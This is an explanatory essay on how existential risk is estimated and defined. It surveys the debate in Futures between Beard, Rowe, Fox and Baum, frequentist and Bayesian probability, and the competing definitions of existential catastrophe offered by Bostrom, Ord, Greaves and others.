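# Assessing existential risk: what counts as an existential catastrophe and how its probability can be estimated

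## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Existential risk assessment means estimating how likely humanity is to go extinct or its civilisation to collapse, and working out which dangers contribute most. Researchers call an event that ends humanity or ruins its future an existential catastrophe, though they disagree about exactly what the term covers. The possible causes they study include nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence. A probability for each would help anyone with a limited budget choose which dangers to reduce. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six.

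Researchers cannot estimate the probability of human extinction or the collapse of a global civilisation from past frequencies, as an insurer does for house fires, because neither has ever happened. The review *Extinction of the human species* describes several obstacles. Some of the relevant events are so rare that there is little evidence about them. Others have no precedent, so researchers rely on expert judgement. Still others would result from several interacting trends, which makes their likelihood hard to estimate. Some researchers give estimates anyway and acknowledge that they are rough. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), for example, had no historical record from which to estimate the chance of extinction from biological weapons. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, they used three different approaches and described the resulting figures as "initial guesses" or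 order-of-magnitude approximations.

Humanity's survival so far is some evidence about its risk of extinction from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true yearly risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of one in 87,000, the chance of surviving would be about one in ten, so they call a risk below that only "likely". Survival is much weaker evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years. Even if a hazard had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would have a nearly even chance of surviving it for eighty years.

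### The exchange in *Futures*

In 2020 three articles in the journal *Futures* addressed how to produce such estimates and what to do with them. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had already complained, in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, that researchers and commissions kept calling the risk of extinction high without any rigorous method behind the claim. They compared seven ways of estimating a probability, including asking an assessor for a number, building up a judgement from separate pieces of evidence, and having a computer work through many possible worlds. Their criteria included the effort a method takes, its credibility with policy makers and its accuracy in other contexts. They advised researchers to combine the methods.

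Five years later, in the working paper *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), Thomas Rowe and SJ Beard doubted Tonn and Stiefel's advice. They thought that pooling the results of every method obscures which method suits which job. Both were at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, and Rowe was also in the philosophy department at Virginia Tech. Beard is described as a research associate at CSER with a background in philosophy on the Hear This Idea podcast page *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*.

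In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) assessed ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and utility. They found that no single method was best. Their sharper criticism was that researchers in the field keep repeating figures from poorly executed studies when more robust estimates exist. The paper appeared online on 3 December 2019, before its publication in the journal's 2020 run, and was later reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024).

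Seth Baum replied to the survey in 2020. He holds a doctorate in geography and has been executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he co-founded, since 2011, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). In his summary of the reply on GCRI's website, Baum calls the survey excellent. He argues that estimating the probability of existential catastrophe also requires studying severity, because a nuclear war, for instance, counts as one only if its harm passes some minimum. He also notes that the methods the survey rates as giving good results tend to be hard to use. He adds that a probability estimate arguably matters only when it affects an actual decision.

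The survey's authors answered in a short rejoinder, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), *Existential Risk Assessment*. CSER dates it to 27 July, ahead of the October volume that holds Baum's reply. They declared themselves in broad agreement with him and chose three matters for further thought:

- the normative aspects of terms like "existential catastrophe", where normative means involving a judgement about what is good, bad or required;
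- the easy gains still open to researchers in choosing and applying methods;
- the importance of context when somebody makes a probability claim.

Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that rigorous methods are harder to use, but argue that the field could easily become both more rigorous and more accessible. The dispute is friendly, and much of it is about emphasis. Baum stresses how demanding good analysis is, while Beard, Rowe and Fox stress how much of the existing work could be improved with little effort.

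### What the survey gathered

Beard and colleagues drew on 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, though at one point they count 66 sources. The hazards include volcanoes, asteroids, space weather, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and accidents in particle physics experiments. In 45% of the sources, including all those on artificial intelligence, the estimate relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument.

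How Rowe and Beard found their material affects what such a percentage can mean. For the 2018 working paper, they started from three existing collections: a list of resources that Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015, the bibliography of a report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong on twelve global risks, and an early version of a semi-automated database of publications. They then followed up citations and asked colleagues. A search like that finds numbers already circulating in the field, which suits a complaint about bad figures in circulation. It is a weaker basis for saying how common each method is among all the estimates anyone has made, and that caution probably applies to the 45% too.

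The claims also differ in subject. Some concern extinction, some concern a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some concern only an event such as a nuclear war, with no stated level of harm. The survey deliberately treats existential risk broadly so that it can include them all. Baum, in a newsletter about the exchange, likewise called existential catastrophe "roughly synonymous" with global catastrophe, while other writers reserve the term for something much worse.

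### Hazard, severity and risk

A hazard is a possible source of catastrophe, such as an asteroid, a virus or a nuclear arsenal. Severity is the amount of harm an event does on some stated measure, such as the share of the world's people it kills. Beard and colleagues use a common formula that defines the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, which is the average harm expected if it occurs.

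A hypothetical hazard with a 1% chance of killing 1% of humanity this century has the same expected loss as one with a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. Both equal 0.01% of the world's people, but only the second hazard could end humanity. This may be why people who study extinction so often set a minimum severity and report only the probability of reaching it, instead of multiplying probability by severity. Ord's one in six is such a probability, and "existential risk" in everyday use often means one too. The survey also covers only methods for estimating probability. It notes that if the severity of every threat were held constant at human extinction, probability would be all one needed to know.

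Anyone estimating a probability must also specify a period, since a risk of one in 14,000 a year adds up to about 0.7% over a century. They must also make an assumption about human behaviour, because an alarming estimate can prompt efforts that reduce the danger. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce a risk about as hard as they did at the time of the estimate. They suspect that this overstates future danger in most cases, since it leaves out new technology and better governance. But they allow that economic development can make global systems more fragile, in which case the assumption would understate the danger.

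### Two meanings of probability

Statisticians and philosophers disagree about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as how often an event occurs in repeated cases or, more exactly, the value that this frequency approaches as the number of cases grows. For example, one claim that Rowe and Beard catalogued puts the chance of an influenza pandemic in any given year at 4%, because the world has seen about ten in 250 years. The attraction of this view is its objectivity, since two people who use the same records and the same definition of a pandemic will get the same answer. But the answer changes if they use a different definition or a different period of history.

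Human extinction has never happened, and nobody can rerun the twenty-first century many times to count how often it does, so its probability can't be calculated from observed frequencies. Some related events have left a record, such as supervolcanic eruptions, which geologists can date. But someone must still judge how an eruption of a given size would affect humanity's chances of survival, and Rowe and Beard concede that this judgment is partly subjective, however good the geology is.

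On the Bayesian view a probability is a degree of belief, which evidence revises. The assessor begins with a prior, the belief held before the new evidence comes in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the revised belief.

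Suppose a virologist gives a 1% chance that a newly found animal virus can spread between people. A laboratory test comes up positive for 90% of the viruses that can and for 5% of those that cannot. This virus tests positive. The overall chance of a positive result was 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0585. The revised probability that the virus can spread between people is therefore 0.009 divided by 0.0585, or about 15%.

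A colleague who began at 10% would arrive at 67% from the same result, a large gap given that the two agree completely about the test. After two more independent positive tests, the first person would reach 98% and the colleague 99.8%, so their starting points would hardly matter. Existential risk research seldom gets those extra tests, and Beard and colleagues note that where evidence is sparse, the prior has a disproportionate influence on the final figure. They add that anyone who gives a subjective probability must still set out their reasons, so that others can challenge or update it.

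The survey nonetheless discusses the two notions of probability interchangeably, for practical reasons. Bayesian thinking dominates the study of existential risk, while frequentist thinking is more common in some areas the field has to deal with, notably public health, and the survey was meant to judge the quality of methods without taking sides. Rowe and Beard had remarked that some policy makers still look down on the Bayesian interpretation, or at least prefer the frequentist one.

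The drawback of this choice is that 0.1% a year from a long geological record looks the same in a table as 0.1% a year from one scholar's hunch. Strictly separating the two kinds of estimate would be hard, however, because a single estimate may contain both. Rowe and Beard's catalogue includes Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of how likely a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 is to end in full-scale nuclear war. Hellman multiplied several probabilities together. One was a frequency, based on his count of three events in fifty years that might have set off such a crisis. He had no cases to count for the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, or that this would lead to all-out war, so he relied on the opinions of people who had been involved in 1962, including President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

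## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Hellman's calculation stops at all-out nuclear war. Such a war might kill a tenth of humanity or nearly everyone, and the survivors might or might not rebuild. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on the definition. Some writers count only extinction. Others count any disaster that does more than a stated amount of harm, any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, or any event that sharply lowers the expected value of the future.

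Four imaginary cases show where these definitions part ways:

- A war destroys civilisation and kills most people. The survivors live as subsistence farmers for 500 years, after which their descendants rebuild and do as well as humanity would have done without the war.
- A dictatorship takes over the world with little bloodshed and never loses power. Billions of people go on living, nearly all of them badly.
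- People change, through evolution or their own technology, until their descendants no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*. The new species lives at least as well as the old one.
- Birth rates fall and skills disappear over two thousand years, with no single disaster. A few million subsistence farmers remain, and civilisation never returns.

### Extinction alone

The narrowest definition of an existential catastrophe, and the easiest to apply, is extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define this as "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They recommend the term "extinction risk" whenever it will do, because everyone understands it. *Extinction of the human species* keeps to this definition as far as possible and focuses on "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?"

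Cotton-Barratt and Ord still reject extinction as the definition of existential catastrophe, and they use an example to explain why. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to be able to call the takeover the catastrophe, because humanity had lost its chance of a good future long before the eruption, and without the volcano something else would eventually have caused its extinction.

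Even extinction needs careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with "the extinction of the human species" and identifies two problems with it. First, humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to decisions. The definition must therefore specify premature extinction. Second, the end of the human species need not be bad from an impartial point of view if people gradually evolved into, or were replaced by, other intelligent and sentient beings.

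Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She rejects "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" because people would not be extinct if they had left Earth empty and settled comfortably on other planets. She specifies "Earth-originating" because the survival of some unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of everyone descended from life here.

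She considers this concept useful but too narrow for the field's purposes. It leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and extreme climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

### Who belongs to humanity

Greaves's broad reading of "humanity" is common in the field. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, also uses the word for intelligent life that originated on Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sees no grounds for thinking that the biological species is what we have reason to value, and adds that permanently closing off any change in human biological nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord, in *The Precipice*, likewise extends "humanity" to any new kinds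 of moral agents that humans give rise to.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, disagrees with both of them, although she too thinks that humanity is more than the number of living *Homo sapiens*. She imagines three cases: a disaster that leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population; a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason; and a world in which everyone lives a wretched life. The species survives in each case but loses some combination of ability, achievement and flourishing. She suspects that most people would say humanity had ended, or would at least find the outcome as troubling as extinction.

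Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. If those capacities were enough, whoever had them, humanity could continue after the last human died, in computers that run copies of human minds or in conscious artificial intelligence. She bases the requirement for human bodies on a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos who makes discoveries and music, but it can matter to us that humans do. On this account, a future of thriving machines without humans is no better than extinction.

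Her definition matches some strong intuitions, but it also counts a permanent dictatorship in which everybody is miserable as extinction, even with billions of people still alive. The 500-year collapse is awkward too, because if the survivors lose enough of their culture and prospects, humanity seems to go extinct and then come back. For estimating probabilities, it is probably clearer to keep "extinction" for the disappearance of everyone and use another term for ruined lives. The disagreement about successors would remain, though, because it concerns what is worth preserving.

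### Thresholds of harm

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* gives two numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed counting any disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population.

With about eight billion people alive, 10% is 800 million deaths, eighty times the lower threshold of 10 million. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of the world's population at the time, so it was a global catastrophe only by the lower threshold. Bostrom and Ćirković used the term loosely, for any risk that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*.

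A threshold can also be a kind of event, such as the collapse of civilisation. In his summary of the survey on GCRI's website, Baum writes that Beard, Rowe and Fox set the minimum severity of an existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation, whereas other studies set it at extinction. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that defining the term is a crucial concern, but they use it more loosely than Baum's summary suggests, to cover "human extinction, civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe commonly associated with these things".

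The last few words of that phrase set no lower limit, so Baum's version is tidier than the survey's wording. The breadth does no harm in the survey's evaluation of methods, but it becomes a problem when a reader compares two of the resulting percentages as if they described the same event.

People with different philosophies can agree on whether an event has crossed a numerical threshold. But the threshold measures only the damage done at the time, not what happens afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, even though their death tolls are only one percentage point apart, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the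 Earth may stay habitable for a billion more.

### Lost potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) originally defined an existential risk by its lasting effects, as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A global risk is "endurable" if humanity could recover from it or learn to live with the consequences, and "terminal" if it would kill everyone or cripple humanity beyond recovery. A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years are both endurable, although Bostrom stresses that both would be horrible.

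Bostrom's definition does not depend on the number of deaths. He wrote in 2002 that a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites a more recent estimate that such a war could kill over two billion people through famine, though other modellers expect a much milder effect on the climate. If that estimate is right, the death toll would be more than twice the 10% threshold. The war would still not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, provided that the survivors could eventually recover.

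The 2013 version of the definition covers "premature extinction" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Bostrom divides the possibilities into four classes by reference to technological maturity, by which he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the greatest that is feasible:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity.
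- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or collapse and recover in an endless cycle.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity gets there in a way that is hopelessly and irreparably bad. One example is a rich world run by machines that have no consciousness.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there in good shape and something later ruins its prospects.

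The slow decline belongs under permanent stagnation. A dictatorship could belong under stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on whether it blocks technology or misuses it. Bostrom finds some kinds of stagnation implausible, such as an endless cycle of collapse. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation each time but never strong enough to kill everyone, and it would have to recur however much each civilisation learned from the one before. The longer the cycle runs, the more likely humanity is to leave it, either by going extinct or by advancing beyond it.

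In *The Precipice*, Ord gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since extinction destroys that potential and so needs no separate mention.

Some critics object to stretching the word "existential" this far. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that Bostrom's "terminal" events include some that people would live through. It also finds that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean the end of the species, as CSER did on its website. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise the dominant approach for defining existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value instead of by extinction. They object to the values involved as much as to the wording.

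Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but she replies that the broader concept would still need a definition if it had a different name. That seems right, though it doesn't help a reader who sees "existential risk: 10%" in a newspaper and reasonably assumes it means a 10% chance of everyone dying.

### From potential to expected value

The weak point in Bostrom's definition is the word "permanent". Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their story about the totalitarian regime so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out exactly the kind of event that people want to avoid. If it does count and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent. They say the problem arises because potential comes in degrees, and the takeover greatly reduces it without eliminating it.

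They propose instead to count any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value". "Value" here means whatever we care about, much as "desirable" did for Bostrom. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units on some scale, permanent life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1%. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, so it counts as a catastrophe when it happens, whether or not anyone escapes later.

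If the chance of escape then disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on how bad life under the regime is. If it were worth 5 units instead of nothing, expected value after the takeover would be 5.95, and losing the chance of escape would reduce it to 5. Few people would call that 16% loss a large fraction. If humanity does escape, expected value jumps back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a jump an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien, and suggest the origin of life as a past example.

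The concept of potential is still usable if someone can explain how to measure it, and Greaves tries several ways. One is to equate potential with the value of the best future that remains possible. But almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate everyone. More seriously, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves the best future still possible, so potential measured this way would hardly fall.

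Another way to define humanity's potential is by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. Greaves thinks this excludes the cases that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe because humanity will not follow the best course. The remaining option is to weight the value of each possible future by its probability, but then "potential" is another name for expected value, and she prefers the plainer term.

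### Judging by results or by prospects

Before settling on expected value, Greaves considers judging events by how they actually turn out. An existential catastrophe would then be any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

Nobody could be sure at the time whether such a catastrophe had happened. If a dictatorship took over, people would have to wait to see whether it lasted. This is inconvenient but doesn't refute the definition, because they could still discuss the probability that the takeover was a catastrophe. Her odder example is somebody who helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent tyranny. Judged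 by its results, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe.

Greaves shows that requiring a catastrophe to be terrible in itself, as a tsunami is, would exclude even the standard examples. Most of the harm in early extinction or a permanent tyranny comes in the centuries afterwards. Requiring instead that the harm follow in a reasonably predictable way makes the definition depend on what somebody could have foreseen, and at that point it is simpler to define catastrophes by expected value.

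Her test can be written as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

E(V) is the expected value of the world's history given the evidence at the time. E_C(V) is the expected value supposing C happens, and E_X(V) is the same for immediate, painless extinction. α stands for a "large fraction". Greaves suggests it might be 90%, but would also accept 50%. In the earlier example, the takeover reduced expected value from 100 to 5.95 when life under the regime was worth 5 units. If extinction is worth 0, the loss is 94.05 out of 100, so the takeover meets the threshold at either figure.

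### Whose probabilities

Expected value depends on probabilities, and writers disagree about which kind to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Bostrom prefers something like the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable person would have on the available evidence. The choice affects whether the first atomic bomb test counts as an existential risk. Some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, so the objective chance was zero. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who carried it out could not rule out the danger.

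Greaves leans towards using the probabilities that a given person's evidence supports at a given time. The assessor can't rely on observing how those probabilities change when the event occurs, because extinction would leave nobody to update them. Instead, the assessor has to suppose that the event occurs and recalculate. There are two ways to do this, and they differ in a case Greaves calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over, and people hope to overthrow it, but advanced technology has made it permanent. At first only the inner circle knows this. Later everyone else finds out.

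Suppose that before the discovery people reasonably gave a 10% chance that the dictatorship was permanent, and that the future is worth 0 if it is and 100 if it is not. The expected value of the future is then 90. The usual way to take in new information is to condition on it, which means keeping only the possibilities in which the discovery happens. In nearly all of those the dictatorship is permanent, so expected value falls to about 0, and learning the bad news counts as an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong to Greaves, because the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery only revealed it.

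She therefore uses counterfactual imaging, an operation from decision theory. The assessor asks what would follow if the discovery happened, holding fixed everything it would not cause. The discovery does not make the dictatorship permanent, just as a falling barometer does not cause a storm. The chance of permanence therefore stays at 10% and expected value at 90, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. She admits that one could accept the other answer without wasting any resources, so she prefers imaging mostly because it fits how people use the word "catastrophe".

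The definition still has difficulty with catastrophes that people already know about. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since. The evidence in 2023 already includes the dictatorship, so supposing that it happened adds nothing to that evidence, and the definition no longer counts it as a catastrophe. Greaves's main reply is that the judgement is relative to a time, and that the takeover *was* a catastrophe on the evidence people had before it occurred.

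Objective chances would avoid the difficulty, but physics may not supply suitable ones. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event ever changes the odds. Greaves suggests using the chances we speak of in ordinary life and politics, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. But someone must then decide which level of description supplies these chances, such as biology, psychology or political science. She finds this approach unhelpfully complicated, but allows that others might reasonably choose it.

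Her preferred definition adds one more condition, making an existential catastrophe the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She adds "permanent" to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as in extinction, but none of the dangers that people actually study resemble this case. "Permanent" has to describe the prospects at the time of the event, because making it depend on what happened later would bring back the problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's definition.

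### How the cases come out

| Case | Extinction alone | At least 10% of people killed | Lost potential | Lost expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse reversed after 500 years | No | Yes | No, because humanity recovers | Yes if recovery looked unlikely at the time; otherwise no |
| Permanent dictatorship | No | No, if few people die in the takeover | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement by a successor species | Yes for *Homo sapiens*; no if descendants count | No | No, if the successors live well | No, if the successors live well |
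| Slow decline | No, while anyone survives | No, because nobody dies early | Yes | Yes for the whole decline; perhaps not for any one step |

The definitions disagree most about the reversed collapse. In terms of expected value, the size of the loss depends on the chance of recovery just after the war. A 90% chance would mean an expected loss of around a tenth of the future's value, while a 10% chance would mean a loss of around nine-tenths, even though civilisation does recover in the story.

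In 2013 Bostrom thought one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why they would not. In 2002 he had mentioned that they might fail because we may already have used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach. Two people can therefore accept the same definition, agree about how many people the war would kill, and still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

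Slow decline raises a different problem, because all these definitions refer to an event. Suppose that half of one per cent of the remaining value is unexpectedly lost each year. No single year is a catastrophe, but after about 140 years half the value has gone. One version that Greaves considers handles this well, because it uses the objective chances at two dates to measure how much expected value was lost between them, and the dates only have to be far enough apart. Under the other definitions, an assessor has to treat the whole decline as a single event or find an early decision that made it inevitable. Bostrom takes the second approach to his slowest scenarios, and argues that people may have to stop such a process before it starts.

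### A definition for forecasters

People who ask others for probabilities need a definition that everyone interprets the same way. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project to find out why people disagree about the risk from artificial intelligence. The team had hoped to stay close to Ord's definition. But Jhrosenberg, who worked on the project, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred, or whether humanity had lost its long-term potential.

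One definition of existential catastrophe covers extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if either of two conditions begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years without a break: world output below 1 trillion dollars a year, in 2022 prices, or a human population below 1 million. For comparison, world output in 2022 was roughly 100 trillion dollars and the population was about eight billion.

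This wording removes most of the ambiguity, but it also excludes some of the cases that led people to look beyond extinction. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would produce more than 1 trillion dollars a year, so it does not count, however miserable they are. The slow decline does not count either, because it takes too long to begin. A thriving successor species might count as a catastrophe if its members were not "human" and fewer than a million humans remained. A probability given under this definition therefore covers a different set of outcomes from Ord's one in six.

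More detailed wording might cover the missing cases. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt suggested a question about a takeover by artificial intelligence. Forecasters would consider whether people had intended the systems as successors and, if so, whether those people would later think it would have been much better to have kept control or built systems with better aims. He called it unfortunate that the wording had to be so complex. Forecasters would also have to judge what people would regret, a kind of judgement that the figures for output and population had avoided.

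The precision of the million-year condition helps people understand one another, but it does not make their forecasts testable, because nobody will ever check whether they came true. The condition also excludes a collapse that lasted 900,000 years, which is not obviously different from one that lasted a million.

### How large a loss

Any definition that refers to a "large fraction" of value also needs a threshold. Greaves accepts a vague threshold, α, because she thinks the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. This is good enough for many purposes, since extinction counts as an existential catastrophe at any reasonable threshold. The threshold matters more when a decision rule depends on it. Bostrom, for example, recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

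If α is 50%, a future that loses 49% of its expected value is OK and one that loses 51% is not, though they are almost equally good. The rule also gives no reason to prefer a future that loses 1% to one that loses 49%, since both are OK. Yet even a small loss is enormous on Bostrom's own figures. He estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be at least 10 million billion future lives. One per cent of that is 100 trillion lives, more than 10,000 for every person now alive.

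Bostrom offers the rule only as a rule of thumb for setting priorities, and it would work well if nearly all the events worth worrying about would destroy either almost all of the future's value or almost none of it. Extinction would certainly destroy almost all of it. But a stable world government that allowed people decent lives and blocked most further progress could destroy almost any share of it, depending on how much of that value one thinks lies in the progress.

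## Whether the term carries a value judgement

How much of the future's value lies in progress depends on what makes a future good, so a historian or a volcanologist cannot determine it. In their rejoinder to Baum, Beard and colleagues raised a concern about value judgements in the field's vocabulary, writing that terms like "existential catastrophe" "can be both normative and non-normative".

On a non-normative reading, "existential catastrophe" names a kind of event that people can identify by looking at what happened, such as everyone dying or the population staying below a million for some stated period. On a normative reading, a person who calls something an existential catastrophe is also judging it to be terrible, so applying the term requires a view about which futures would be terrible.

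A single article can use both readings. In their survey, Beard and colleagues counted extinction, collapse and any major catastrophe "commonly associated" with them. Anyone could apply that last phrase, whatever their own values, by noting which disasters scholars discuss in the literature. But Beard and colleagues also argue that people must decide which risks to study and reduce first. That argument depends on the normative reading, because the fact that scholars discuss an event is no reason to spend money on preventing it.

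### The value words in the definitions

Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, which is openly evaluative. Ord's shorter version omits "desirable", but "potential" still implies it, since the word is not meant to cover humanity's potential for bad outcomes such as torture. *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference article from the effective altruism community, explicitly describes potential as "all the value that would be realized if our species survived indefinitely". Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the word "value" itself. The word "catastrophe" is also evaluative, because calling an event a catastrophe implies that it is bad.

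Defining extinction involves fewer value judgements than defining other existential catastrophes, but it still involves some. Calling extinction "premature" implies a view about how long humanity ought to last, and counting a successor species as survival implies a view about what is worth preserving.

### Same facts, different percentages

The rejoinder's point has a consequence for probability estimates. The following argument is a reconstruction, not Beard, Rowe and Fox's own wording:

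1. Under the leading definitions, an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe only if it would be bad enough.
2. Two people can agree about what an outcome would be like and how likely it is, and still disagree about how bad it would be.
3. They can therefore disagree about whether it counts.
4. The probability of existential catastrophe is the combined probability of all the outcomes that count.
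5. They can therefore give different probabilities of existential catastrophe without disagreeing about the world.

Suppose that Amina and Boris both see a 1% chance that humanity will go extinct this century and a 4% chance that it will permanently revert to a society of small farmers. They agree about how many farmers there would be, how long they would live and how often they would go hungry. Amina thinks these lives would be well worth living and that the loss, though sad, would be nothing like extinction, so she reports a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. Boris thinks that nearly everything worthwhile in humanity's future lies in what it might still discover and become, so he reports 5%.

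In Greaves's terms, suppose Amina and Boris both value the future they would otherwise expect at 100 and extinction at 0. Amina might value the farming society at 60 and Boris at 5. If an existential catastrophe must destroy more than half of expected value, the outcome qualifies on Boris's valuation, a loss of 95, but not on Amina's, a loss of 40.

Someone who saw only the two figures would think Boris was five times as pessimistic as Amina about wars and volcanoes, and might send both assessors a better model of how societies recover. If the model persuaded them to halve the chance of a permanent farming society, Boris's estimate would drop to 3% and Amina's would stay at 1%. The gap would narrow because both thought this outcome less likely, but they would still disagree about whether it counts as an existential catastrophe.

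There are more possible answers than these two, because philosophers also dispute whether extinction would be bad. Greaves explains that the usual case for thinking it enormously bad follows most naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. The implications of "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, are less clear. Philosophers who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think extinction bad. A few writers think early extinction would be good on balance, because of what humans do to other animals.

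Chandra, a third assessor, accepts all of Amina and Boris's facts but cares mostly about suffering. She might think the farmers' hunger and disease terrible but a painless extinction no catastrophe, in which case she would report 4%. Greaves concedes that her definition, which compares outcomes with the badness of extinction, would not work for people like Chandra, who would need a different standard. But she expects that they would still want some concept of existential catastrophe, for example to cover a permanent totalitarian takeover.

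The argument has two weaknesses. First, real assessors seldom agree on all the facts. If Boris pictures the farmers as miserable and Amina pictures them as content, part of the gap between 1% and 5% is an ordinary disagreement that evidence could reduce. Second, moral realists, who hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks, would object to the last step. On their view Amina and Boris do disagree about the world, since one of them is wrong about the worth of a farming life. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that Amina and Boris need not disagree about anything that observation or a model could settle. Even this conclusion is a problem for researchers who want to compare percentages.

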